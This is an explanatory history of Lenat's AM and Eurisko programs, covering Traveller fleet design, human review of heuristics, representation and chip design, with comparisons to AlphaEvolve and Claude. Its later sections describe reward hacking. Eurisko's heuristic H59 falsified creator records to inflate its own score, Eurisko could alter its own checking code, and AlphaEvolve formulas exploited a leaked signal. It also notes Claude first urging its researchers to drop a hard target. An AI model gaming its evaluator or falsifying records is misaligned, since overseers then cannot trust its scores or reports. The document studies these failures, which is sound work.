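Eurisko began by altering its fleets at random. Patterns then emerged that favoured more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour, and Eurisko used them to restrict later alterations. The Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 over many battles, because a fleet could buy enough armour to make them harmless. Eurisko gradually gave up agility for armour and replaced huge guns with large numbers of small missile weapons.

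Eurisko found some of the strangest ships in its fleet by accident. In one simulated battle, the only survivor on one side was a lifeboat, so small and agile that none of the enemy's weapons could hit it. Eurisko made a rule to include one such ship in every fleet, and a more general rule led it to look for a ship that could destroy such a ship. It eventually designed a slow, unarmoured vessel with the largest available guidance computer and a single accelerator weapon. Players usually ignored this weapon because it did nothing to heavy armour, but it was very easy to aim.

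Eurisko also found that the best choice was usually close to an extreme, without quite reaching it. Most of its final ships had an agility of 2, just above the minimum, and the fleet had 96 ships when the limit was 100. Munn, Clark and colleagues, in *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*, give a list of the designs, which players of the game exchanged by email in 1995:

| Class | Number | Tons per ship | Agility |
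|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 2 |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 4 |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 0 |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 0 |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 6 |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | 0 |

The list came from a fan club's file, but it matches Lenat's account on the total of 96 ships, the 75 of the main type and their agility. The match is less clear for the specialist ships. Lenat mentions one tiny evasive ship and a couple of large ones to hunt such ships, while the list has seven Wasps and three Quellers, the classes that seem to fit these roles.

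### The morning review

At each morning review, after about 12 hours of machine time, Lenat deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he "understood and liked". A good heuristic he did not understand would therefore get no reward from him, though it might still do well in simulated battles.

He also noticed the value of some designs that Eurisko had failed to recognise, and caught flaws in its rules. He thought Eurisko would have corrected these flaws eventually, but only after wasting a huge amount of time. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win.

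Johnson reports that Eurisko simulated about 10,000 battles to produce the first winning fleet, and that each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes. Over Lenat's total of 1,300 processor hours, that is about 7.7 battles an hour, or 92 in the 12 hours covered by each review. The average battle would then have taken just under 8 minutes, which is within Johnson's range.

However, the two totals probably cover different periods. Lenat gives the 1,300 hours in a paper that also describes the 1982 tournament, while Johnson's 10,000 battles all came before the 1981 one. Only 720 hours passed between the afternoon when Lenat entered the energy gun and the same time on 4 July, so 1,300 hours of processing would have required almost two machines running day and night. If some of the 1,300 hours belong to 1982, there were more than 92 battles per review in 1981. Judging by battle times alone, there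 could have been anywhere from 24 half-hour battles to 360 two-minute battles in 12 hours.

Spending even two minutes reading about each of 92 battles would have taken Lenat three hours every morning. He probably spent most of his time on the new rules, since each could sum up many battles. Operators today also have too much to read. Liang and colleagues showed eight engineers and researchers a ShinkaEvolve run of only 50 programs, and one complained of "lots of information, but none of it helps me understand". In a later test with 12 people, EvoMaestro improved their understanding and reduced their mental workload. That makes informed steering more likely, but these results don't measure whether the search finds better programs.

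How much time an early deletion saves depends on whether the bad rule would have led to others. Suppose, as a made-up example, that Eurisko runs for 12 hours a night and makes a bad rule that takes up 5% of the first night, or 36 minutes. The rule might take the same share every night, or it might lead to more bad rules like it, so that the time lost grows by a quarter each night.

| Toy example | Hours lost if deleted after 1 night | Hours lost if deleted after 10 nights | Hours saved by early deletion |
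|---|---|---|---|
| Steady share | 0.6 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Share grows by a quarter each night | 0.6 | 20 | 19.4 |

At 7.8 minutes a battle, 19.4 hours is enough for about 150 more battles. Most of the saving comes from the later nights. In the growing case, the rule wastes 45 minutes on the second night and about four and a half hours on the tenth.

The example assumes that the operator can recognise a bad rule, which can be hard. Energy guns cannot hit anything at long range, and Eurisko concluded from their failure that weapons with this kind of limitation were probably not worth buying in quantity. The guns had failed because of armour, so the reasoning was wrong, but Lenat still considered the rule a good one. An operator who checked only the reasoning would have deleted it.

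### The 1981 and 1982 tournaments

The first tournament took place in San Mateo, California, and had six knockout rounds. Neither Lenat nor anyone else connected with Eurisko had ever played the game or seen it played. In a typical battle, the opponent started with 20 ships and Eurisko with 96. The first exchange of fire sank about 15 of Eurisko's ships and 5 of the opponent's. After the second exchange, the opponent had 11 ships left and Eurisko had 70. After two more, the opponent had 1 and Eurisko had 46. The battle ended in the next exchange.

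The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. Later opponents before the final gave up in the first or second round of combat. The opponent in the final also had heavily armoured ships with few large weapons, but none fast enough to evade fire and none designed to hit ships that were.

Lenat pointed out to his opponent in the final that if Eurisko's fleet began to lose, he could leave only his unhittable ship at the front, withdraw the rest for repairs and effectively restart the battle. He could repeat this until he was winning. The opponent checked the numbers and surrendered. Eurisko had designed the ship, but Lenat explained the threat. The opponent had also got part of the way to the same design without Eurisko.

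Experienced players had laughed at the fleet. Kenneth Hagler, a player in the 1995 discussion, could see why, since most of the ships were so clumsy that they were hard to miss. None could make a long journey without external fuel tanks, a serious weakness in a continuing campaign but not in a single tournament battle. Another player, Hans Rancke-Madsen, suspected that the many weak weapons served as armour, because the rules let a defender choose which system in a category a hit would destroy. Lenat says the ships' single lasers were also there to absorb damage.

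The organisers then changed the rules. Among other things, they banned repairs during battle, which made the unhittable ship almost worthless. According to Johnson, they announced the final version only a week or so before the 1982 tournament. Lenat said this would not have been enough time to find a winning design in the first year. A week of nightly runs on one machine would have allowed about 640 battles at the average rate, compared with 10,000 for the first fleet.

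But Eurisko still had its more general rules, and its preference for near extremes soon led it to a ship with almost no defence, which had a key role in the new fleet. Most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour, the reverse of the year before. Eurisko won again, despite more laughter from players. In the final, the opponent resigned without firing because of Eurisko's offensive ships.

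The second win is good evidence that some of Eurisko's rules were useful beyond the first version of the game. It doesn't show how much Lenat contributed by selecting the rules over many mornings. The general rules were also more about the game than about naval warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, enough for the ship to keep fighting unimpaired.

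The organisers told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, and he withdrew.

### When to hold back

Lenat had little experience of Traveller that might have led him to reject a strange design. He had much firmer opinions about mathematics, and AM would have lost its two best ideas if he had acted on them.

AM defined a maximally divisible number as one with more divisors than any smaller number. The sequence begins 1, 2, 4, 6, 12, 24, 36, 48, 60. Lenat disliked the time AM spent on these numbers because he "knew" that primes were far more valuable.

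AM had good reasons to continue, however. The definition was simple, the numbers were extreme cases of an interesting operation, and they were neither very common nor very rare. AM factorised them into primes and found a regularity. Lenat then developed the idea into a small theory by hand. He later learned that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915 and found the same regularity, though Ramanujan's methods were very different and the results only partly overlapped.

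The pattern in the factorisations follows from how divisors are counted. Adding 1 to the exponent of each prime and multiplying the results gives the number of divisors, so 12 = 2² × 3 and 18 = 2 × 3² both have 3 × 2 = 6. Since 12 is smaller, 18 cannot be maximally divisible. Exponents can be swapped this way between any two primes, so in a maximally divisible number a larger prime never has a higher exponent than a smaller one.

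AM also applied Goldbach's conjecture to geometry, which Lenat again considered a waste of time. AM took the angles whose size in degrees is a prime number up to 180, together with 0 and 1. It found that the sum of two of these could come within one degree of any angle from 0 to 180. Lenat had trouble thinking of a smaller set that would do as well.

Lenat's liking for an idea was no more reliable. He and AM both placed a high value on numbers that are the sum of two primes in exactly one way, such as 8 = 3 + 5. AM proposed several conjectures about these numbers by analogy with unique factorisation, but its experiments refuted every conjecture.

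Lenat counted only two moments of great insight in AM's work and about twenty times as many of stupid misdirection, so these cases don't show that an operator should trust every odd choice. An operator who stopped AM at all of these moments, good and bad, would have been right about 40 times out of 42, but AM would have lost its two best ideas. The operator would also usually have saved little time, since a typical bad concept took only a minute or two.

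Bad rules in Eurisko could cost hours, so there was a stronger case for stepping in. Even there, the operator has to consider what a mistaken deletion would cost. In the toy example, suppose that a deleted rule turns out to be valuable and Eurisko would need 200 hours to find it again. If p is the chance that the operator is right to call the rule bad, deleting it after one night rather than ten is worthwhile on average only if:

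19.4 × p > 200 × (1 − p)

Deleting the rule is worthwhile only if p, the chance that the operator is right, is above 91%, so an operator who is right nine times out of ten should leave it alone for now. Waiting one more night for evidence loses only 45 minutes, and lowering a rule's Worth is easier to reverse than deleting it.

An operator can also judge a task by the reasons for it rather than the appeal of its subject. AM had sound reasons for studying maximally divisible numbers, even though Lenat disliked the topic. Its loop with the empty set just repeated one result. Repetition is therefore a better reason to interrupt than an unpromising subject, though a lull can look unpromising too.

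Lenat let AM carry on, so it is possible to count the times he misjudged it. Nobody can count how many rules he was wrong to delete from Eurisko, because a deleted rule had no further chance to prove useful.

### Keeping agents on a difficult target

In a recent case, the operator had to stop the program from giving up. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the AI company's researchers used one of its language models, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for better attacks on encryption. One target was a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds.

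After the first runs, Claude reported that there was nothing easy to find and that the target should change. A researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its agents' instructions to make them look for new ideas, and found some for the six-round version of the cipher. The researcher asked why it was not attempting seven of the full cipher's ten rounds.

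Over the next day or so, the researcher sent three more substantive messages, asking for new attacks instead of simple ones, telling Claude "we don't want to change the targets", and finally asking again for hard findings. The messages set the problem and the standard for results but contained no cryptography, leaving the choice of method to Claude. Three days later, Claude found the main idea for an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one.

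There is some evidence that the first message mattered, because the search had been producing nothing and then changed direction. It is harder to tell whether the last three were necessary, because no parallel run went without them. The same persistence could have spent a similar budget, about $100,000, on a hopeless target, and a company would be less likely to announce such a run. The post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, describes the AES attack as much less interesting than another result from the same project.

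That other result was an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The operator had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. They mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. Two agents investigated what became the key idea. The first rejected it as infeasible, but the second kept going and made it work. After exchanging messages, they agreed that the attack was effective. No person had to overrule the first agent, because the search did not depend on one agent's decision to drop an idea.

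## Changing the heuristics and the representation

Besides steering his programs, Lenat changed their heuristics and vocabulary between runs. He first wrote more heuristics for AM, then spent several years trying to make heuristics improve one another, and finally redesigned the format he wrote them in.

Adding heuristics was an obvious fix, because AM's rules suited sets better than numbers, but Johnson reports that it raised the hit rate only slightly. People would also have had to write new rules for every field AM entered. Builders of expert systems, which apply a specialist's rules to tasks such as medical diagnosis, had the same difficulty because they had to get the rules from the specialist. Lenat (1980), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, calls this the bottleneck in building such systems and suggests that in the long run programs could learn through discovery instead.

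### Heuristics that work on heuristics

Lenat began in 1976 by applying AM's methods, unchanged, to heuristics. He writes that "time after time, the results were terrible." The rules these methods produced were almost always useless, and some were harmful.

At that stage, the working part of a heuristic consisted of two slots, IF for the condition and THEN for the action. Each slot held a single block of Lisp code, and many of these blocks were more than a page long. The program altered them with its modification rules, which are functions that make new concepts or heuristics by changing or combining old ones. These functions swapped and deleted pieces of code without any information about what each piece was for.

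Lenat did not consider changing the format until 1979. He later acknowledged that the computer scientist Saul Amarel had predicted both the problem and its solution in 1968.

### Why AM had worked

To explain the failure, Lenat went back to AM's success. AM defined each concept with a short Lisp program that returned true or false. For a set of sets, the program amounted to this:

set-of-sets(x) = x is a set AND every element of x is a set

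When AM had to generalise this concept, it could replace "set" with "list" in both places:

new-concept(x) = x is a list AND every element of x is a list

AM treated the new program as a definition of something similar to a set of sets but more general, and might later search for examples of it. In this case this was correct, since a list of lists is a good concept, but AM had only replaced one word with another.

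Lenat concluded that AM had been searching a space of short Lisp programs rather than mathematical ideas. The search succeeded because a small change to one of these programs often produced another short program with a mathematical meaning. John McCarthy had built Lisp on mathematical foundations, so many mathematical ideas have short definitions in it. Lenat and Brown therefore asked where the meaning of AM's discoveries lay, and argued that representation is crucial to forming theories.

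AM's starting concepts helped in a similar way. They included bags, collections that can hold the same item more than once. Bags suit arithmetic because the inputs to 2 + 2 are two copies of the same number, and a set would keep only one. Lenat therefore saw little significance in AM's later discovery of arithmetic. Researchers in an old field have already worked out a good representation, so a programmer who starts from it gets a misleading picture of how hard discovery is.

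AM lost this advantage as it went on. It built new definitions out of old ones, so the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same modification rules rarely produced anything useful. Heuristics had this problem from the start, since their code was already longer than AM's longest definitions.

Lenat gives a simpler example of how a format can make changes safer. Suppose a program has three rules for cleaning up chemical spills, one each for sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid, and all three prescribe lime. The lime runs out, and the program replaces it with lye in every rule. This works for acetic and hydrochloric acid, because the lime only had to neutralise them. It fails for sulphuric acid, because lime also forms an insoluble compound that settles out of the liquid, and lye does not. If each rule has a separate slot for its justification, the program can limit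 the replacement to the rules where the lime was only meant to neutralise the acid.

Lenat still held his earlier view that AM declined because it lacked new heuristics. He thought a program would run short of heuristics even with a well-matched representation, and that good heuristics might not be enough if the representation was badly matched. Haase's point about results that a program cannot reuse is compatible with both explanations.

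The evidence for Lenat's account is mostly retrospective. He admitted that his argument was circular, because he drew his conclusions from the same runs he used them to explain. Between AM and Eurisko he changed the heuristics and the control structure as well as the format, so we cannot credit the improvement to the format alone. A cleaner test would run the same heuristics on the same concepts written in two formats.

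### Four remedies

Lenat lists four things that could have helped AM once its definitions became long:

- new modification rules
- new heuristics to guide the changes, so that AM relied less on luck
- new slots, or a different programming language, so that definitions became short again
- a good interface to a human expert, so that person and program could work together

Lenat expected new modification rules to turn up only rarely. They are very general operations, such as composing two functions or weakening a condition, and there are few to find. Eurisko began as an attempt to supply new heuristics, but he came to think that new slots and a human expert were more powerful and plausible remedies.

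Lenat then played down the role of the human expert, arguing that the fields Eurisko explored had no experts. Traveller did have experienced players, but their experience led most of them to choose the wrong kind of fleet. In chip design, nobody yet had expertise in the three-dimensional devices that Eurisko would invent, but an expert in making chips changed the course of the work. The argument is also weaker for mathematics, which has plenty of experts and is where AM had got into trouble.

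### Breaking up the heuristics

To find new slots, Lenat looked through the IF and THEN code for recurring pieces. Many heuristics, for example, printed a message near the end. He added a slot called ThenFinallyPrint, moved the print commands into it, and left out the details they all shared. He repeated this for other kinds of test and action until no heuristic had a plain IF or THEN slot. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3.

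*Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, describes Eurisko doing the same to H65, a heuristic for simulating electronic devices. H65 originally contained code to check whether the current task was to simulate a physical device. Many other heuristics contained the same check for different objects, so Eurisko defined a slot called IfSimulating. H65 then needed only the entry "PhysicalDevice" in that slot, and the program rebuilt the full check from it when needed.

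Eurisko then found that many heuristics stored the result of some search in a variable called SpaceToUse. It made a slot for the search, which removed the code for storing the result. Many entries in the new slot picked out one type of item from a larger collection, so Eurisko made another slot for these. H65's instruction to find the solid-state materials among a device's parts was then written as just two words, Parts and SolidStateMaterials. Changing one of those words is far more likely to give a sensible rule than changing a word in a page of code.

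Naming a common chunk of symbols can make a rule much easier to find by random search. Suppose a language has ten symbols, A to J, and one useful rule reads A B C D A B C E. A program that picks eight symbols at random will write this rule on average once in 10⁸ attempts. If the common chunk A B C is named X, the rule becomes X D X E. The language now has eleven symbols, and a program that picks four at random will write the rule on average once in 11⁴ attempts.

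| Toy vocabulary | The useful rule | Chance per random attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 symbols | A B C D A B C E | 1 in 100 million |
| 10 symbols and the name X | X D X E | 1 in 14,641 |
| The same, plus 50 names the rule doesn't use | X D X E | 1 in 13.8 million |

The name X makes the useful rule about 6,800 times easier to hit, but it makes useful rules without the chunk harder to hit. The chance of hitting F G H J, for example, falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 14,641. The fifty extra names remove nearly all of the benefit. New names therefore help only when they stand for something common, which is why Lenat looked for repeated code first. Eurisko altered existing rules with some guidance instead of picking symbols at random, so these numbers illustrate the effect but are not an estimate of its size.

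According to Lenat, Eurisko's modification rules began to produce a high percentage of good heuristics again as the code got shorter. He gives no before-and-after percentages, but his work on Lisp programming offers a comparison within a single program.

Lenat had described about 200 common Lisp functions to Eurisko as concepts, along with about half of Eurisko's own functions, and let it try to improve them. It succeeded only with functions that he had written out in slots, each holding a small piece of code with a known format and purpose. The code in the ThenDefineNewConcepts slot, for example, always created new concepts and took about ten seconds for each. In ordinary Lisp code, almost any random change caused an error. Eurisko often removed a condition joined to others by AND, but in Lisp AND can mean "do these in order". A function might check that a list isn't empty before reading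 its first item, so removing the check could make the next step fail. Eurisko eventually formed a heuristic that distinguished this use of AND from the purely logical one.

Eurisko's format for simulated evolution was even simpler, with each animal represented as a list of features that could each change. Eurisko detected that animals that became worse at defending themselves did better if they also became more sensitive to nearby predators. It made a heuristic to change such features together, and one offspring soon had thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears all at once. Lenat reports that the animals improved quickly under heuristics of this kind but hardly at all under random changes.

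The redesign of the heuristics remained incomplete. H65 still kept most of its physics in two large blocks of code, because Eurisko seldom recommended splitting up a heuristic's actions. Most of the successful new heuristics, in chip design and elsewhere, had altered conditions and unchanged actions. Lenat and colleagues did not know whether this pattern was due to the nature of heuristics or a defect in the program. Lenat's diagnosis would predict it, though, since the conditions were in small pieces and the actions were not.

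### Back to mathematics

Eurisko first worked in set theory, where AM had also started. In 1978 Lenat began condensing AM's heuristics with the artificial intelligence pioneers Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon, and 50 new rules came to cover most of what 243 had done. With these rules, Eurisko spent about half its time making the same kinds of discoveries as AM, a quarter on awful concepts, and a quarter trying to make new heuristics and slots. It rarely tried to make them, but each attempt took a long time.

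Eurisko later covered number theory too. It discovered most of the number theory concepts itself, and Lenat then tidied them by hand. Eurisko started with about 200 mathematical concepts in all. In about 500 hours of running, it considered another 1,000 and judged 200 of them interesting, and people who inspected those 200 agreed. The 200 interesting concepts included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful new types of slot.

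One of the heuristics was to look for a fast algorithm for any inverse function the program was going to use, even once. Eurisko had found that multiplying numbers was quick, but listing all the ways to factorise one was so slow that searching for a better method first would have saved time. Three of the new slots let a heuristic test whether a new function was less original than it looked, because it always gave the same answer, returned its input unchanged, or did the same thing as the function it came from.

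Eurisko found 11 heuristics in 500 hours, or about one every 45 hours. None was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had lacked when it ran out of discoveries. Lenat suggests that great mathematicians may have left little in these fields for a program to find by simple induction and analogy, or that he may have organised Eurisko's mathematical knowledge too rigidly and traditionally.

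An operator who believes the field is exhausted should move the program to another, while one who blames the organisation of knowledge should redesign it and try again. Eurisko's record slightly favours a redesign. Across all its fields, it defined about one new type of slot for every seven heuristics, but in mathematics it defined seven new types for eleven heuristics. It may have lacked vocabulary there, though the numbers are too small to establish this.

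### Chips at the wrong level

In July 1981 Lenat began using Eurisko to design three-dimensional microchips, which stack layers of silicon and metal. James Gibbons, a professor at Stanford, had made the first few. Most of the rules of thumb in use came from flat chips, so Eurisko had a chance to find better ones. William Sutherland, who knew both chip design and artificial intelligence, joined the project.

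Lenat's team first described devices in terms of electric charge moving through silicon. Chipmakers add impurities to silicon to give it extra electrons, which makes it n-type, or a shortage of electrons, which makes it p-type. Eurisko placed n-type and p-type regions in contact, applied electric fields and worked out what would happen. It soon rediscovered the standard transistors and the diode. The team expected this, because they had chosen a vocabulary that gave well-known devices short descriptions. To find new devices, Eurisko would have needed many more equations, and rules for when to use them.

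Gibbons quickly decided that this level was too low. The 1983 paper says that the team then moved to conduction paths, which describe only what connects to what. But the chip paper, which is more detailed, says that they considered this level briefly and rejected it because it allowed too many designs that nobody could build. They settled on tiles, in which every region was a cube of about the same size and a device was an arrangement of cubes. If Eurisko found an interesting arrangement, Gibbons would work out how to make it.

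The five kinds of tile were n-type silicon, p-type silicon, undoped silicon (called channel), metal and insulator. In the basic switch, a channel tile sits between two n-type tiles, with a metal tile above it. A high voltage on the metal connects the n-type tiles. If the outer tiles are p-type instead, a low voltage connects them.

The new level was not enough by itself. Eurisko at first combined tiles at random, making a device three tiles wide, three deep and three high every 0.9 seconds. Silicon layers alternated with metal layers. With three kinds of silicon tile and two kinds of tile in the metal layer, a device with two silicon layers and one metal layer has 3¹⁸ × 2⁹, or about 198 billion, possible forms. Eurisko would have needed more than 5,600 years to make them all. In thousands of hours on several machines, it produced few useful designs.

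One result was a very compact flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit of memory. The researchers were poor at picturing these devices and could not see why it should work, so they built models from coloured ceramic shower tiles. They found that Eurisko had introduced a bug while modifying its own code. The bug made it treat the device's right edge as joined to the left edge upside down. The flip-flop would work if somebody gave it a half twist and fused its ends into a Möbius strip, but this was not a practical way to make memory.

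The team then let Eurisko use about a hundred general heuristics from its earlier fields. Each design now took about 30 seconds, but one heuristic, which made structures more symmetrical, succeeded immediately. It added a second metal tile below the channel in the basic switch, so a high voltage on either metal tile connected the n-type tiles, which computes OR. With p-type tiles, the same structure computes NAND, which is true unless both inputs are true. The twelfth device combined the two structures in a cross that computed both functions at once and could be packed tightly with copies of itself. Gibbons made a working version in his laboratory in April 1982. He had already invented one of the other devices independently.

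The published success rates are hard to reconcile. Lenat and colleagues put the rate for random search below one in a billion in one passage and at one in 10,000 in another, with heuristics raising it to one in 10. The 1983 paper gives a rate of one in 500. The one-in-a-billion figure can't come from counting devices, since making a billion of them at 0.9 seconds each would take 250,000 hours. The one-in-10 figure may come from the early designs, as six of the first twelve were valuable. The one-in-500 rate may cover a longer period after Eurisko had found the valuable designs that were easy to find.

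| Search | Success rate | Machine time per success |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 0.9 seconds a design | 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 hours |
| With heuristics, 30 seconds a design | 1 in 10 | 5 minutes |
| With heuristics, 30 seconds a design | 1 in 500 | About 4 hours |

If the long-run success rate was one in 500 for the guided search and one in 10,000 for the random search, the heuristics saved no machine time. The devices they helped find are better evidence for them. Six of the guided search's first dozen designs were valuable, and at its average rate a dozen designs took about six minutes. Earlier, a month of random search had produced little.

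### Who chooses the search space

Eurisko could extend its own vocabulary to some degree. One of its heuristics split any type of slot whose lists averaged three times as long as those in other slots. In chip design, the Parts slot filled with dozens or even hundreds of entries for each device. Eurisko detected that gates, wires and doped regions had different formats, and gave each its own slot. It also separated input terminals from the rest. Lenat considered this one of the most important things Eurisko could do in the long run, though it rarely did so.

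Replacing electric charges with tiles was a different kind of change. Eurisko split Parts by sorting entries it already had, and it could detect the need for this from its own records. To choose tiles, the researchers had to decide which facts about a chip to ignore, and they rejected conduction paths because of something they knew about manufacturing. Eurisko's records could not have shown that a design was impossible to build, because its simulator tested only what the device did. People also wrote the new simulator. Eurisko then adapted easily and was designing with tiles within a week.

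AlphaEvolve handles long code differently, by using a language model to rewrite programs. Because the model has learned a great deal about what code usually means, it can change several distant lines together and keep them consistent, which AM's modification rules could not do. This makes it less important to cut programs into three-line pieces, but it leaves open what the programs should represent.

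Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve can evolve a solution directly, a function that constructs the solution, or a search algorithm that looks for it. Its developers expect functions that construct a solution to suit problems with very symmetrical answers, because such functions are short. They expect search algorithms to suit less regular problems. A person chooses among these options, writes the evaluator, and marks the code that AlphaEvolve may change.

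*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, describes applying AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. In search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that each get a fixed time to look for a good mathematical object, and scores each program by the best object it finds. Evolving search programs is close to Eurisko's aim of discovering heuristics, except that a program's success is much easier to measure. In generaliser mode, AlphaEvolve must write one program that solves the problem for every size, such as every whole number n.

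The mathematicians chose the mode, and they found that expert advice in the prompt nearly always improved the results. They sometimes got a program that generalised better by showing AlphaEvolve only its solutions for small values of n. As in Lenat's work, a person who understood the problem could improve the search by narrowing what the program had to work with. But AlphaEvolve had far more freedom within those limits than Lenat's programs did, because its language model could use any method it had learned and write it in ordinary code.

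More recent systems leave more of the setup to the program. In Anthropic's work on the AES cipher, for example, Claude chose the mathematical approach. In a project like that, the model would make the decision Gibbons made about the level of description, unless a person objected.

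## When the program's own scoring misleads it

A person who leaves the setup to the program still needs to check whether the search is working. The scores are the easiest thing to check, but they can rise while the search stalls. If the evaluator gives high scores to something worthless, the program makes more of it, and an operator who watches only the scores will think the run is going well.

AI researchers call this reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting it, defines it as optimising a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* gives a definition that is easier to measure, in which the score on an easily computed stand-in improves while the real objective stays the same or gets worse. Neither definition requires the program to know that it is cheating, so AM's loop with the empty set, which kept scoring well,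 was a mild case.

An evaluator that measures the right thing can still make mistakes when it has too little data, but more data tends to correct them. For example, AM's own experiments refuted its conjectures about numbers that are the sum of two primes in only one way. When the evaluator measures the wrong thing, further tests with the same evaluator only confirm the mistake.

A correct score can still mislead, as Georgiev and colleagues found in their work with AlphaEvolve. They asked it for a set of N numbers that would give few distinct sums and few distinct products when combined in pairs, using arithmetic that wraps around at a prime p, with N close to the square root of p. With the best known method, the larger of the two counts is about N^(3/2). With p near a billion, and N therefore about 31,600, AlphaEvolve did slightly better. The counts were correct, but the mathematicians traced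 the gain to features that they believe become negligible as N grows, so it would have been a mistake to assume that the improvement held at every size.

### The heuristic that took the credit

Each of Eurisko's concepts had a slot that named its creator, either a person or a heuristic. One of the first heuristics that Eurisko made, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, one point below the maximum. Lenat was excited, but when he examined the rule he could not see what it did so well. He then monitored it closely as it ran and found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

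In Johnson's version, the heuristic looked through the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its own name in their creator slots. In the other account, it claimed credit for conjectures instead of concepts, but it did nothing useful in either version.

H59 falsified the records that Eurisko used to work out which heuristics deserved credit, so it did not need to change its own Worth directly. An operator who checked only the scoring formula would have found nothing wrong. Other things being equal, Eurisko preferred to run heuristics with a higher Worth, so H59's false score could take time from useful ones. Eurisko also searched its creator records for patterns in what each heuristic had produced, and H59 was filling those records with false entries.

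Lenat's habit of rewarding only the rules he understood protected the search here, because he looked more closely when a rule scored 999 without any visible benefit. A rule that had inflated its own score to only 600 might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Protected code

Eurisko's heuristics had full access to the program's code, so they could have altered a check meant to stop them from assigning themselves unearned credit. Lenat found this kind of manipulation particularly hard to prevent, and he eventually set aside a small body of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

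This was a retreat from Lenat's aim of letting Eurisko improve any part of itself, since he now had to stop it from changing some of the code that checked the rest.

AlphaEvolve has this separation from the start, since its evaluator lies outside the code it may change. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a project in which the separation was not enough. The mathematicians were studying a step-by-step procedure for smoothing out the singular points of a geometric shape, and wanted a formula to measure its progress. In the first few runs, some formulas "cheated" by using information that only reflected how long the procedure had been running and revealed nothing about the shape.

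In these runs, AlphaEvolve had used a signal that people had accidentally left in the data. It had not changed the evaluator. Protecting the evaluator's code stops a program from rewriting it, as H59 in effect did, but the evaluator can still measure the wrong thing. The mathematicians therefore also logged each formula's failures and plotted its values on a reference case, which gave them something to inspect besides the score.

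### The heuristic that deleted itself

H59 gave a useless rule a high score. Another of Eurisko's heuristics made the opposite mistake. It rated all machine-made heuristics as terrible and called for their deletion. The heuristic arose during what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment" by the program. It was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to delete it among the first, which ended the problem.

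Lenat attributed this to luck. If Eurisko had held 21 machine-made heuristics and deleted them in random order, it would have deleted ten others, on average, before the one responsible. Protecting the evaluator's code would not have helped much, since deleting poor heuristics was part of Eurisko's normal work. The rule was flawed because it selected heuristics by their origin, even though Eurisko had records of how each had performed. An operator can limit the damage from such a rule by keeping copies of whatever the program deletes.

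### Faster code that was sometimes wrong

Eurisko's changes to its own Lisp code are a less clear-cut case, because some of them helped. Lisp has two common tests for sameness. EQ checks whether two things are the same object in memory, while EQUAL compares their contents. Two separately built copies of the list (1 2) pass EQUAL but fail EQ. EQ is faster because it doesn't compare contents.

Eurisko collected examples of both tests and correctly conjectured that anything that passes EQ also passes EQUAL. One of its heuristics then suggested adding EQ to the front of EQUAL, so that the slower comparison would run only when the quick one failed. To Lenat's surprise, this saved time. The change had exposed a small bug in Xerox's version of Lisp that made EQUAL needlessly slow on identical objects, and programmers fixed it at once.

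That change was safe because EQUAL still gave the same answers. Eurisko then went through its own code replacing EQUAL with EQ, and sometimes EQ with EQUAL. A few of these changes were improvements, but most replacements with EQ caused bugs and most replacements with EQUAL were useless, since Lenat had chosen between the tests fairly carefully when he wrote the program.

Eurisko was following a general heuristic to replace a function, wherever possible, with one that uses fewer resources and can often do the same work. Because the replacement doesn't always work, the risk of an error grows with each substitution. If each substitution has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that 20 are all correct is only about 36%.

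Eurisko made a similar discovery about joining lists. The function APPEND makes a copy, while the faster NCONC alters the original, which can cause errors in any other part of the program that uses it. From cases like these, Eurisko defined a class of fast but dangerous functions, which Lenat considered a useful idea for Lisp programmers. It also discovered the concept of an atom, an indivisible object in Lisp. It could then overwrite data that Lisp stored with atoms and wreck the system it was running on, which Lenat found hard to prevent.

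Eurisko could measure a saving in time immediately, but a bug might not appear until much later. The same risk arises when a program speeds up its own evaluator. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) describes using AlphaEvolve to make verification code run up to 10,000 times faster. The speedup is valuable because scoring usually takes the most computation in such a search. But a fast verifier that is sometimes wrong would make every later score unreliable, so someone has to confirm that it gives the same results as the slow one.

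### When a loophole is a discovery

Eurisko's Traveller fleets also exploited flaws in the rules of the game. Lenat writes that this was "not in itself bad", because he wanted to win the tournament, not to learn about real warfare. If he had been designing ships for a navy, choosing a crew of 101 to exploit a rounding rule would have been worthless, even though the same fleet would have received the same score in the simulator.

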